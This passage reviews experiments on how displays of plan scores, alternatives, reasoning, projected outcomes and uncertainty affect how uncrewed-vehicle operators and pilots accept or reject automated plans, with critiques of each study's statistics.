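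Nine of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion first still worked out at least one substantially different route in Case 3, compared with five in the sketching group and three among those who could request a route. Several found the safer western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. Seeing no other option, they went back to the computer's suggestion without examining the storms around it as closely as they had the turbulence. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

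This matters for the measures described earlier, because an experimenter who counted only whether operators looked at alternatives would have judged this group the most careful. Looking at alternatives helps only if people apply the same tests to the suggested plan. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. They also point out that planning by hand did not always protect pilots. The one pilot in the sketching group who chose the eastern route picked the next leg that looked best at each point and never compared the whole route with a western one.

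Case 1 gives stronger evidence that a computer's route can change how people think about a problem. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. Most of those with a computer-generated route took it, while six of the ten in the sketching group stayed further from the storm, a statistically significant difference. The sketching pilots drew their routes leg by leg, so they had to zoom in where the shorter path passed close to the forecast storm, which led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked at the finished route on the national map and saw no problem. Both choices were reasonable in this case, so the result does not show that the extra caution was an improvement.

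The computer's suggestions helped in Case 2. Because of headwinds, going south of the storm took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group still went south, and three in that group had not checked the winds on the map. All ten pilots who first saw a suggestion went north.

These two cases allow a rough estimate of when an early suggestion is worthwhile. Compared with sketching alone, it led four more pilots in ten to the better route in Case 2 and three more in ten to the poor route in Case 3. If taking a slow route and accepting a dangerous one were equally harmful, suggestions would do more good than harm if at least 43% of them were like the one in Case 2. If accepting a dangerous route were ten times as harmful, that share would have to be at least 88%. The exact percentages are unreliable because they come from two cases with ten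 pilots in each group, but the estimate shows why a scheduler that is usually right may still need safeguards against bad plans.

Operators of uncrewed vehicles may have more difficulty than these pilots. The pilots were experts planning for one aircraft, with time to sketch several routes. An operator with four vehicles in motion has less time to examine each proposal, and most participants in the OPS-USERS experiments had little or no experience with such missions. But a bad plan may do less damage in OPS-USERS, since the operator can soon replace it.

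### Operators with and without a plan score

None of these experiments compared operators who saw a plan score with operators who didn't. In the 2012 study, the performance plot was part of the basic OPS-USERS screen, and the researchers varied only how the scheduler calculated the score. Layton and colleagues varied when and how pilots received a route, but all the pilots saw the same kinds of figures for fuel and time. The 2010 study varied how often the scheduler prompted operators to consider a new plan.

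These results therefore can't show whether displaying a score makes operators accept more plans, trust the scheduler more or complete missions more successfully, or whether it does harm by encouraging them to accept bad plans. Participants may have relied heavily on the score or ignored it and looked at the map. Even a strong correlation between scores and acceptance would not show that displaying the score influenced operators, because they might accept high-scoring plans for the same reasons that the scheduler rates them highly, such as covering more ground.

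A direct test would give all operators the same plans and randomly decide who sees the scores. Some of the plans would have to be bad by a standard independent of the objective function, and researchers would count acceptances of good and bad plans separately. A third group could see scores unrelated to the quality of the plans. If that group accepted high-scoring plans as readily as the group with accurate scores, operators would be swayed by high scores whether or not the scores were accurate.

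Such an experiment would need more participants than most of those described here. Suppose that operators without a score refuse 60% of bad plans, as the pilots who saw a suggestion first did in Case 3, and that an accurate score would raise this to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the researchers would need about 80 decisions on bad plans in each group. With three bad plans per operator, each group would need at least 27 operators, and probably more because decisions by the same person tend to be alike.

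## Which ways of comparing plans help operators choose?

The following experiments vary what people see when they compare plans or consider a change, but none is that direct test. In some, researchers timed how quickly people could find a fact on a chart. In others, they scored the missions that people went on to run. Neither method measures appropriate trust, which requires operators to accept good proposals and refuse bad ones. A display could improve speed, mission scores or appropriate trust without improving the other two.

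### StarVis

MIT researchers designed the StarVis display after an earlier scheduling aid backfired. They tested both in MAUVE, a simulator in which one operator supervises four uncrewed aircraft that attack targets at scheduled times. The schedule exists before the mission starts, and the operator arms and fires each weapon by hand. If the schedule looks too tight, the operator can ask a simulated commander to delay a target. Requests made 15 minutes ahead nearly always succeed, while last-minute requests fail. The operator learns the length of a delay only when the commander grants it, and the delay can make the aircraft late for other targets.

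The earlier aid dimmed the timeline except where two or more aircraft would need the operator at the same time, and it recommended which target to delay. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, report that when a mission needed frequent replanning, people with this aid scored significantly lower than people with a plain timeline. They kept requesting delays to resolve clashes far in the future and neglected the aircraft that were about to fire. The evidence is thin because only twelve people took part. Brzezinski and Cummings (2006), in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, list four versions of the timeline, so if the groups were equal, only three people used each.

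StarVis replaced the recommendation with a picture of the consequences. Each aircraft has a grey rectangle, which stays plain if no problems are expected in the next 15 minutes. Triangles appear on the left for targets the aircraft will reach too late, and on the right for targets that will need the operator's attention at the same time as another aircraft. High-priority targets are shown at the top, medium-priority at the side and low-priority at the bottom. A taller triangle means more targets.

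A list next to the rectangle shows the targets with problems. When the operator ticks a target, the display previews the schedule as it would be if the commander agreed to delay that target. Yellow triangles mark problems that the delay would create, triangles that are part grey and part yellow mark problems that would remain, and grey triangles mark problems that the delay would remove. In the researchers' example, delaying a medium-priority target would remove one low-priority target from the clashes but make the aircraft late for a high-priority one, so an operator who saw the preview would have good reason not to ask the commander for the delay.

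StarVis has two versions, which show the same information until the operator ticks a target. The local version changes only the shape for the aircraft assigned to that target, and it allows one tick per aircraft. The global version puts all the problem targets in one list, lets the operator tick several, and shows their combined effect on all four aircraft. Cummings and Brzezinski (2010), in *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management*, call the global version "quasi-global" because it previews only the changes the operator thinks of trying and does not search for the best overall schedule.

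Fifteen students and young professionals without military experience took part in the experiment. Five used the local version, five the global version and five a timeline without StarVis. Each had 90 to 120 minutes of training and then ran two 30-minute missions, one with seven replanning events and one with 13. Participants raised their mission score by destroying targets and photographing the damage. They lost points for mistakes such as attacking a forbidden target, and lost five points for every delay request.

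| Comparison | Mission score | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Local against no StarVis | Local higher (p = 0.009) | Local higher (p = 0.004) |
| Local against global | Local higher (p = 0.004) | Local higher (p = 0.013) |
| Global against no StarVis | No significant difference (p = 0.903) | No significant difference (p = 0.775) |

The pattern was the same when the researchers left out the deduction for delay requests. However, the awareness result adds less evidence than it seems to, because it partly counts the same mistakes as the mission score. The researchers calculated awareness from four signs. Two of them, missed targets and damage that an aircraft took in threat areas without the operator reacting, also lower the mission score.

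Cummings and Brzezinski also credit the local version with fewer delay requests and lower reported workload, but the statistical evidence for these effects is weaker. The number of requests did not differ significantly between the displays. The difference in reported workload was close to significant between the local and global groups (p = 0.052), but not between the local group and the one without StarVis. All three groups answered chat questions at similar speeds, so there is no sign that either version took much spare attention.

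### Why did the global version not help?

The researchers think the global version showed more than people could absorb during a mission. One tick could change all four shapes, and the operator had to combine them to judge a single delay. Many people repeatedly ticked and unticked the same target to see the schedule with and without the change. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee report an average of 18.2 such switches for the global group and 8.7 for the local group, but according to the other two papers on the experiment, only the global group did this.

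This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The two versions also differed in how they listed the targets and in how many the operator could tick, and either difference could have contributed. The finding of no improvement over having no StarVis is also weak, because an experiment with groups of five would probably not detect a difference much smaller than two standard deviations.

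The local version may also have left out less than its name suggests. Delaying one target moves only that target's time slot, so any new clash must involve the aircraft assigned to it and should show on that aircraft's shape. For a single change, the global version would mostly have repeated the same clash on the other aircraft's shape. It could help more when an operator wanted to combine several delays, but the outcome could then depend on the order of the requests, and the operator had to work out that order alone.

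It also matters which problems a display emphasises. A late arrival meant a missed target unless the operator acted, while a clash only meant a busy period. Participants who removed more late arrivals scored higher (r = 0.55), and those who removed more clashes scored lower (r = −0.37). Cummings and Brzezinski attribute the second correlation mainly to the group without StarVis, which had more clashes to deal with, probably because its members could not see the effects of their delay requests.

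This suggested that StarVis could leave clashes out. The researchers built BarVis, a simpler bar chart that showed only late arrivals, and tested it against the local StarVis. StarVis still did better on the same measures. Cummings and Brzezinski conclude that operators benefit from seeing both clashes and late arrivals. But BarVis also replaced the star with bars, so the missing information may not fully explain StarVis's advantage.

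### Bars, pies and parallel lines

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has studied the narrower problem of how quickly people can read the state of a plan. Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2015), in *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status*, compared a bar chart with a pie chart. Each criterion, such as fuel or arrival time, had its own bar or slice, which was wider for higher-priority criteria. Green meant the plan was on track, yellow a slight deviation and red a severe one. The brightest segment showed whether the value was too high or too low.

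Twelve employees at an Air Force base each answered 192 questions about static charts with three, five or seven criteria. For example, they had to find the state of one criterion or say which of two had the higher priority. The chart disappeared before the possible answers appeared, so the employees could not work backwards from them.

Participants answered 97% of the questions correctly and were significantly faster with the bar chart (p = 0.04). They also rated it easier for finding the state of a criterion. When they compared the two formats directly at the end, most of their ratings did not differ. They slightly preferred bars when there were five or seven criteria and had no preference when there were three.

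Participants in this study did not choose plans, and their accuracy was so high that neither chart could have prevented many mistakes. The value of the extra speed depends on how often an operator needs the chart. If bars made each reading a full second faster and a proposal arrived every 30 seconds, the operator would save about 3% of the mission time.

The laboratory designed the Plan Comparison Chart because a separate bar chart for every proposed plan would take up too much of the screen. The chart resembles a parallel-coordinates plot, which has one vertical axis for each criterion and shows each plan as a line crossing all the axes. The Air Force chart puts the most important criterion on the left, uses wider columns for higher priorities, and marks warning levels with dashed lines.

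Such a plot shows when priorities affect the choice. Suppose higher is better on every axis. If plan A's line stays above plan B's throughout, A has the higher weighted score under any positive weights, and the operator can discard B. If the lines cross, the choice depends on the weights, as in the earlier example of tracking against coverage. A single score for each plan cannot distinguish these two cases.

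However, the scale of each axis can mislead operators. If every axis runs from the worst plan on the screen to the best, arrival times of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 minutes will look as far apart as 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Warning levels help only if they show that all three times are acceptable.

Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020) cite another 2015 experiment by the Air Force group in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, a US Army report. People compared particular criteria across plans faster with this kind of plot than with a chart or a matrix. This result also concerns how quickly people read the display, and people who read it quickly can still choose the wrong plan.

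### One plan or several?

In a later Air Force-funded experiment by Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019), participants completed a series of tasks, choosing a plan for each, to score as many points as possible in a fixed time. Each task had eight possible plans, which the military calls courses of action, that differed in points, time, fuel and the chance of detection. One display showed only the plan with the most points. The others showed the four plans with the most points, the best plan on each of the four criteria, or all eight plans. The single-plan display was significantly less effective than the others, both on objective measures and in participants' opinions.

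This result may be due as much to how the software picked the single plan as to the number of plans on the screen. Suppose one plan earns 30 points in 45 minutes and another earns 20 points in 15 minutes. In a 90-minute window, always choosing the first kind would earn 60 points, while always choosing the second would earn 120. A display that recommends the plan with the most points would steer people towards the one that earns points more slowly. A single plan selected on all four criteria might have done better.

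A shortlist of the four plans with the most points may contain only slow, risky plans. Showing the best plan on each criterion offers more variety, but it leaves out a plan that comes second on everything, which may be the best compromise.

Showing several plans worked better than showing one, but the StarVis version with more information did worse than the version with less. This may be because of where the information appeared. The eight plans were alternatives for a single decision, while the global StarVis spread the effects of a decision over four shapes. Another possible reason is that MAUVE operators had to fire weapons while they compared schedules. No experiment has separated these factors.

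Showing several plans also doesn't guarantee that people will judge them by the same standards, as the flight-planning study found. A parallel-coordinates plot would have shown the pilots' western route and the computer's eastern one on the same criteria, but only those chosen as axes. It would not have shown that two storms might merge unless one of the axes was forecast uncertainty.

A more recent study, *Evaluation of a Human-Machine Teaming Approach for Probabilistic Maritime Mission Planning* (Fouse, Marshall and colleagues, 2022), compared two ways of browsing plans from LADON, a planner for naval missions that launch and recover uncrewed aircraft from commercial ships. LADON's search produces plans with different trade-offs, so no plan is better than another on every measure. The list view gave more detail on each plan, and the model view lined up the measures of many plans for quick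 scanning. Twenty-two participants used both views, half starting with the list view and half with the model view, and rated statements on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Statement | List view | Model view | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was easy | 8.32 | 7.45 | 0.031 |
| I assessed the plans accurately | 6.82 | 8.09 | 0.076 |
| I could use LADON successfully | 8.18 | 9.32 | 0.107 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, and the researchers charted 13 ratings. If there were no real differences, 13 independent comparisons would still have about an even chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Participants also tended to prefer whichever view they used second, which suggests practice affected their opinions. The study does not report whether people chose better plans with either view, so their feeling of accuracy cannot be checked against their performance.

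Participants' comments are more useful for design. People wanted to pick out the best two or three plans quickly and then compare those in depth, and several switched between the views to do so. Fouse and colleagues therefore proposed a combined view, so users would not have to remember one screen while looking at the other.

### The Comparator Display

The US Army Research Laboratory built a prototype called the Comparator Display for crews who direct robotic ground vehicles. Each possible route has a symbol, and the symbol's height above a criterion shows how well the route does on that criterion. The criteria include fuel use, radio signal and avoidance of possible roadside bombs. The last column combines them into an overall score.

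Perelman and colleagues tested whether the display helped users understand a planner's routes, not whether it helped them choose between routes. Ten civilian employees of the laboratory saw one route at a time and had to identify what the planner had taken into account: ease of movement, electronic threats, physical threats such as bombs, or all threats. They completed 44 trials with only a map, then repeated the same trials with the display added. Nine of the ten improved, and average performance rose by about 16%. Since everyone used the map alone first, practice may account for some of the gain.

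The test used an early version that rated each route against the shortest one. Participants found this hard to understand, so the researchers changed the scale. For each criterion, the new version compares every route with the lowest-cost route. A route that costs twice as much scores one point less, and one that costs three times as much scores two points less. This makes differences easy to see, but a route's score depends on which other routes are on the screen.

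This could even change which route appears to be best. The invented example below assumes the overall score is the sum of equally weighted criterion scores. It shows how many points each route scores below the best one on each criterion.

| Route | Cost from jamming | Cost from bombs | Points lost, A and B on screen | Points lost, all three on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
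| B | 20 | 20 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| C | 100 | 5 | Not shown | 9 + 0 = 9 |

Plan A is ahead of plan B until the operator adds plan C. C is the worst of the three overall, but its very low cost from bombs makes A's weakness there look much larger, so B moves ahead even though neither A nor B has changed. Fixed scales would avoid this, and the Army researchers themselves write that the vertical axis must stay consistent from one use to the next.

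### Better displays and appropriate trust

| Study | Reading | Choices or results | Appropriate trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarVis | Not measured | Mission score | Not measured |
| Bar and pie charts | Speed and accuracy | Not measured | Not measured |
| One or several plans | Not measured | Performance on mission tasks | Not measured |
| LADON | Participants' own ratings | Participants' own ratings | A trust rating only |
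| Comparator Display | Accuracy in identifying the planner's criteria | Not measured | Not measured |

The StarVis experiment suggests that operators' opinions of a display can be a poor guide to how well they perform with it. Some participants doubted that StarVis was useful, even in the highest-scoring group. The best performer of all 15 had the local version but reported hardly using it, saying, "I did the same things it did in my head." Brzezinski and Cummings take this as a sign that the display matched how this person already thought. The local group may also have done well partly because one of its five members was unusually able.

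Perelman and colleagues expect the Comparator Display to help crews calibrate their trust. Their test could not show this, because participants never had to spot a bad route. The display also has the same weakness as the what-if previews in OPS-USERS, because it bases its ratings on the threat maps that the planner uses.

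## Does showing projected success and its uncertainty improve decisions?

Other researchers have counted how often people accept good plans and refuse bad ones, which the experiments on comparing plans did not do. They used software that recommends one of two plans and is sometimes wrong, and they varied how much the screen explained. People usually chose better when the screen gave reasons for the recommendation. There is much less evidence that a forecast of the outcome helps, because most experiments added the forecast and something else at the same time.

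### Three levels of transparency

Most of this work uses the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, set out in the US Army report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). An "agent" here is software that plans or acts with some independence, such as an automated scheduler. Transparency is how well the display helps an operator understand the agent's intentions, reasoning, performance and future plans. The model sorts this information into three levels, shown below with invented examples.

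| Level | What the screen shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan, its goal and the current state | Send the boat to search the harbour |
| 2 | The reasoning and constraints behind the plan | Fog would block the aircraft's camera |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | The boat should arrive in 12 minutes, but fog may slow it |

The levels follow a well-known theory of situation awareness, in which people notice things, then understand them, then predict what will happen next, with each step building on the one before. Chen and colleagues say that transparency need not work this way, and that an operator short of time may need only the plan and its projected outcome (levels 1 and 3). But experimenters have nearly always shown each level together with the ones below it. Bhaskara (2017) noted in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a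 review for Australia's defence research agency, that nobody had tested levels 1 and 3 without level 2.

The 2014 model includes uncertainty in level 3, while some later experiments add it as a separate step. A good forecast gives operators a reason to accept a plan, but a warning that the forecast is uncertain gives them a reason to recheck the plan. An experiment that adds both at once can't show which one changed their decisions.

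Chen and colleagues expect transparency to lower trust when it reveals that the software is unreliable. They judge a display by how often operators accept correct recommendations and refuse incorrect ones, the two rates used in the earlier example of ten proposals. They also list another mistake, in which the operator rightly rejects a plan but replaces it with another bad one. This can't happen when there are only two plans and one of them is right, so these experiments make refusing a bad plan easier than it would be on a real mission.

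### The IMPACT display

IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) was a US military research project in which one operator used air, ground and sea vehicles to protect a coastal base. The operator chose a "play" as general guidance, and the software worked out which vehicles to send. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes the displays, which the researchers simplified for experiments with university participants.

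The panel called "Projected Plan Success" has a column for each of four criteria: time, sensor coverage, fuel endurance and vehicle capability. Plans A and B each have a circle in every column, and a higher circle means the plan is more acceptable on that criterion. The order and width of the columns show how much each criterion counts, a layout borrowed from the Air Force's plan-comparison chart. The panel combines level 2 information (each criterion's importance) with level 3 information (how well each plan is expected to do). Perelman and colleagues later drew on the panel for the Army's Comparator Display.

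Despite its name, the panel does not show how likely a plan is to succeed. A circle near the top of the time column means the projected time is good, but the vehicle may still be unlikely to arrive on time.

A hollow circle shows that a projection is uncertain, but not how uncertain. Suppose plan A should take 10 minutes and plan B 12, and A's circle is hollow. If A could take 9 to 11 minutes, it is still the faster plan, but if it could take 8 to 20, B may be the better choice. The circle looks the same in both cases. A text box helps by giving the cause of the uncertainty and the software's assumption. For example, an operator might read that the length of a search is uncertain and that the software assumes a quick one.

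Numerical probabilities are more precise than simply marking an outcome as uncertain, but people often misread them. Cha and colleagues point out that raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the odds only from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 changes them from 19:1 to 99:1. People tend to underrate the second kind of change, which for a scheduler would cut failures from one mission in 20 to one in 100. Cha and colleagues conclude that simply marking an outcome as uncertain can be useful, especially when the display also explains why it is uncertain.

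### Wrong recommendations in three missions out of eight

The first IMPACT experiment used an earlier version of the display. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, gave every participant three blocks of eight missions, one block at each level of transparency. In each mission the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as the second choice. Participants also received messages containing information the software had not taken into account, such as the weather, vehicle status and the commander's intentions. In three of the eight missions in each block, this information made plan B the better choice.

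At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans. The middle level added the software's reasons, in text and in a pie chart of factors such as speed and coverage. The highest level also showed uncertainty about the projected outcome by fading part of the chart and the vehicle's icon and including a sentence such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara gives the rates of correct acceptance and refusal at the two higher levels, and the lowest level's rates can be worked out from the reported gains. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those rates.

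| What the screen showed | Correct acceptance | Correct refusal | Recommendations accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertain projections | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

The share of correct decisions rose from 68% to 86%, although the acceptance rate hardly changed. Participants who saw only the plans did little better than the 62.5% they would have got right by accepting every recommendation.

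Adding reasons improved both acceptance and refusal. Compared with reasons alone, the highest level significantly improved correct refusal, by 14 points, but did not significantly improve acceptance. Cha and colleagues write that this level had a minimal effect on performance compared with reasons alone, which fits the acceptance results but not the refusal results.

That gain is also less precise than it looks, because each person faced only three wrong recommendations per block. The gain is about 0.4 more correct refusals per person in eight missions. The benefit would also be smaller if the software made fewer mistakes. If people accepted right recommendations and refused wrong ones at the same rates, but only one recommendation in 20 was wrong, the highest level would raise the share of right decisions by about 2.6 percentage points over reasons alone, compared with 6.5 in the experiment.

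The extra information did not measurably slow decisions or increase workload. Operators trusted the software's recommendations more at the highest level of information than at the lowest, while trust at the middle level did not differ significantly from either. But the software was wrong equally often at every level, so the higher rating does not by itself show that trust was better calibrated.

These results also don't show that forecasts of success help, because the highest level introduced the projection and its uncertainty together. The warnings are a more likely cause of the better refusals. The software was wrong because it lacked facts that the participant had received in a message, and a warning about fog could remind the participant to consider the message about fog. If so, a warning about anything other than the missing fact would help much less.

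### Separating the forecast from the warning

Researchers tried to separate the effects of projected outcomes and uncertainty in a second IMPACT experiment, reported in papers from 2016 onwards and in a journal article, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020). All participants saw the plans and the reasons for them. The second condition added projected outcomes, and the third also added uncertainty. The software again recommended the worse plan in three out of every eight missions.

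The researchers also redesigned the screen. In the first experiment, the charts for the two plans were one above the other, so participants had to compare them factor by factor. They also made little use of the map. The new version put both plans on the same chart and more information on the map. Differences in results between the two experiments may be due to the layout as well as the information.

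Cha and colleagues report that performance improved when the screen showed uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, participants made the fewest correct acceptances when the screen showed only reasons, more when it also showed the projection, and the most when uncertainty was added. But the early paper she reviewed did not report whether these differences were statistically significant, and she gives no rates of correct refusal for this experiment. The ranking isn't enough to show that the projection itself helped.

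Even that step added circles for projected success, map icons with travel times, and sentences such as one predicting which aircraft would arrive first. Any improvement in decisions might have come from participants looking only at the travel times.

An earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues (2015), which Bhaskara also reviews, gives a clearer comparison. Participants guided soldiers through a simulated town and chose among three routes at each checkpoint, trying to use as few resources as possible. One group saw only colour-coded routes, another also saw the reasoning behind them, and a third also saw a bar chart of how each choice would affect resource use over the whole mission.

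In the second part of that study, which added a robot to the team, participants who saw the forecast used more fuel than those who saw the reasoning without it. Both groups used less fuel than the group that saw only the routes. Battery use did not differ between the groups, and resource use did not differ in the first part of the study. One difference among several measures is weak evidence that forecasts do harm, but there was no sign that adding the forecast to the reasoning helped. Participants also chose their own routes and had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the study can't show whether forecasts help people catch bad advice.

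Forecasts may still help people understand what the software is doing. In a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a simulated robot travelling with an infantry squad and answered questions about it. Those who saw the robot's projected outcomes as well as its reasons understood its reasoning and likely results better than those who saw only its reasons, and they reported more trust. Participants did not choose between plans, so it is unclear whether better understanding would have led to better decisions.

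### Where the studies disagree about uncertainty

| Experiment | Decisions when the screen showed uncertainty | Participants' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, with projection added at the same time | More correct refusals, no significant change in correct acceptances | More trust than with plans only |
| Stowers and colleagues | Most correct acceptances | Lowest usability rating |
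| Selkowitz and colleagues | Not measured | No significant difference in trust from any other condition |

The findings differ mainly on people's opinions of the displays. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, a paper on two experiments with unmanned vehicles, reports that showing uncertainty may lower usability and trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports only that trust stopped rising when the display also showed uncertainty. Both findings could be right if people like forecasts but find warnings about uncertainty inconvenient.

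Bhaskara describes the Selkowitz result as a fall in trust, but the evidence for this is weak. Trust in the condition with uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in any other condition, including the one with projections alone. Mercado's result doesn't directly contradict such a fall, because the difference was between the highest and lowest levels, and the highest level contained reasons and projections as well as uncertainty.

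A fall in trust would not necessarily be bad when the software is wrong in three missions out of eight. A low usability rating could matter more, because operators may ignore a display they find hard to use.

A better test would turn reasons, projections and uncertainty on and off independently, using eight versions of the screen, or six if uncertainty appears only with a projection. Unlike the stacked designs, it would show whether a projection helps someone who has not seen the reasons. It would also show whether uncertainty is useful in itself or helps by correcting an impression the projection created.

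### More good plans accepted, but no more bad ones refused

Extra information can also make people worse at catching mistakes. Bhaskara reviews a 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues in which software recommended changes to a convoy's route. When the screen gave the reason for a recommendation, such as dense fog in the area, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also gave the time of the report, they accepted more wrong recommendations than with the reason alone, and no longer did significantly better than with no reason.

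The time of a report should be useful because fog reported an hour ago may have cleared, but the participants still had to work out what the report's age meant for the route. Operators could face the same problem with an uncertain forecast. They would know that a plan may fail but would still have to decide whether the alternative is any safer.

Larger experiments in Australia found a similar pattern. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions. The best choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The weight of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's figures. Software called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up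 to 25 seconds to decide and learned after each mission whether they had been right.

Every participant completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. The low-transparency screen showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. The high-transparency screen added how the Recommender had calculated each vehicle's figures, which conditions it had included, and the results it projected. The table shows the averages for the 64 students who did not see how confident the Recommender was.

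| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 85% | 91% |
| Correct refusal | 72% | 73% |
| Time for correct decisions | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

High transparency raised the share of right decisions from about 82% to 87%, almost entirely because participants accepted more good recommendations. All the differences were statistically significant except the one in correct refusal.

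The lack of improvement is surprising because the high version made the Recommender's mistakes visible. If the Recommender had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart. Participants still had to find the mistake, correct it and decide whether it mattered, because some mistakes were too small to change the best choice. With a clear chart and a green border around the better vehicle, some may have thought they didn't need to check.

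Tatasciore and colleagues also summarise a less favourable experiment by Bhaskara, Loft and colleagues (2021), in which higher transparency made participants more likely to agree with the software, less likely to reject wrong recommendations and worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The summary does not give the rates, so we can't compare the size of the harm with the gains in other experiments.

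A systematic review by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, is more positive. It cites improvements in both correct acceptance and correct refusal, and better accuracy in an experiment with software called the Recommender. But better accuracy may come almost entirely from accepting more good recommendations, as in the 2024 experiment.

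How often people expect mistakes may explain some of the differences. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the software was. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency helped people refuse wrong recommendations when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Participants may have checked the reasoning less carefully when they expected the software to be right. This would fit the gains in the first IMPACT experiment, where the software was wrong 37.5% of the time, though that experiment also differed in its task and display.

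The same trade-off appears across many kinds of automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but also made people depend more on the automation.

One possible remedy is to let operators choose how much explanation they see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) examined this choice with 73 students who selected vehicles for 150 missions. The researchers based the sample size on the small-to-medium effect (0.43 standard deviations) of high transparency on accuracy in their earlier experiments. Letting people choose could reduce clutter, but the risk in scheduling is that operators who trust a plan too much will see the least reason to open an explanation that would show them its flaws.

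### When a projection is too confident

A projection can be most misleading for the plans an operator most needs to reject. Suppose a scheduler recommends sending a ground vehicle along the coast road, which should take 12 minutes, instead of an inland road, which should take 18. The operator has received a message that a flood has closed the coast road, and the detour will increase the trip to 30 minutes. If the scheduler has no data on the flood, it will still forecast 12 minutes. The missing data causes both the bad recommendation and the favorable forecast.

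Showing uncertainty would help only if the scheduler's calculations allowed for a possible road closure. Otherwise the screen might show a narrow range, such as 11 to 13 minutes, and give the operator another reason to accept the plan. A busy operator might also use the projections to decide which plans to check, and skip this one because its forecast looks reliable.

The other half of the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues gives some evidence of how people respond to stated confidence. For 67 of the students, a label on each recommendation described the Recommender as "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers explained that these meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate. The table combines results from the low- and high-transparency missions.

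| Label | Right recommendations in every 100 missions | Correct acceptance | Correct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 of 50 | 91% | 64% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 of 50 | 87% | 74% |

Participants rejected significantly fewer wrong recommendations when these were labeled "highly confident". They also decided faster and reported less workload. The labels affected how willing participants were to agree, but did not help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. High transparency did not remove the effect, and participants with labels performed no better overall than those without them.

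A lower rate of correct refusal is not always a mistake, since participants had good reason to rely more on the highly confident recommendations. In 50 missions with these recommendations, they refused about three wrong ones but also about four right ones. They made the right decision 88% of the time, but would have done so 90% of the time by accepting every recommendation.

The researchers did not give any group inflated labels, so they did not test the effect of overconfidence, but the results allow a rough estimate of it. With the accurate labels, participants accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations in every 100 missions. If every recommendation had carried the "highly confident" label and participants had responded to it in the same way, they would have accepted about nine, along with about one more right recommendation.

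The real effect could be smaller or larger. The students received feedback after every mission, so they would probably have learned to discount a label that was often wrong. An operator on a real mission may not learn until much later, if ever, whether a rejected plan would have worked. A missing fact could also affect several plans in a row, and the operator could accept them all before noticing that the forecasts are wrong.

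Confidence information had clearer benefits in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), which Tatasciore and colleagues describe. Pilots used an aid to handle in-flight icing. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow bad advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked well on average but meant rejecting the quarter of it that was right.

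The results may differ because a label helps most when it changes people's best default choice. Without other information, a pilot should have rejected advice that was right only 25% of the time. The students should have accepted the recommendation under either label, since even lower-confidence recommendations were right 60% of the time. The label could only help them decide where to check more carefully, and their checking did not become accurate enough to improve the overall result.

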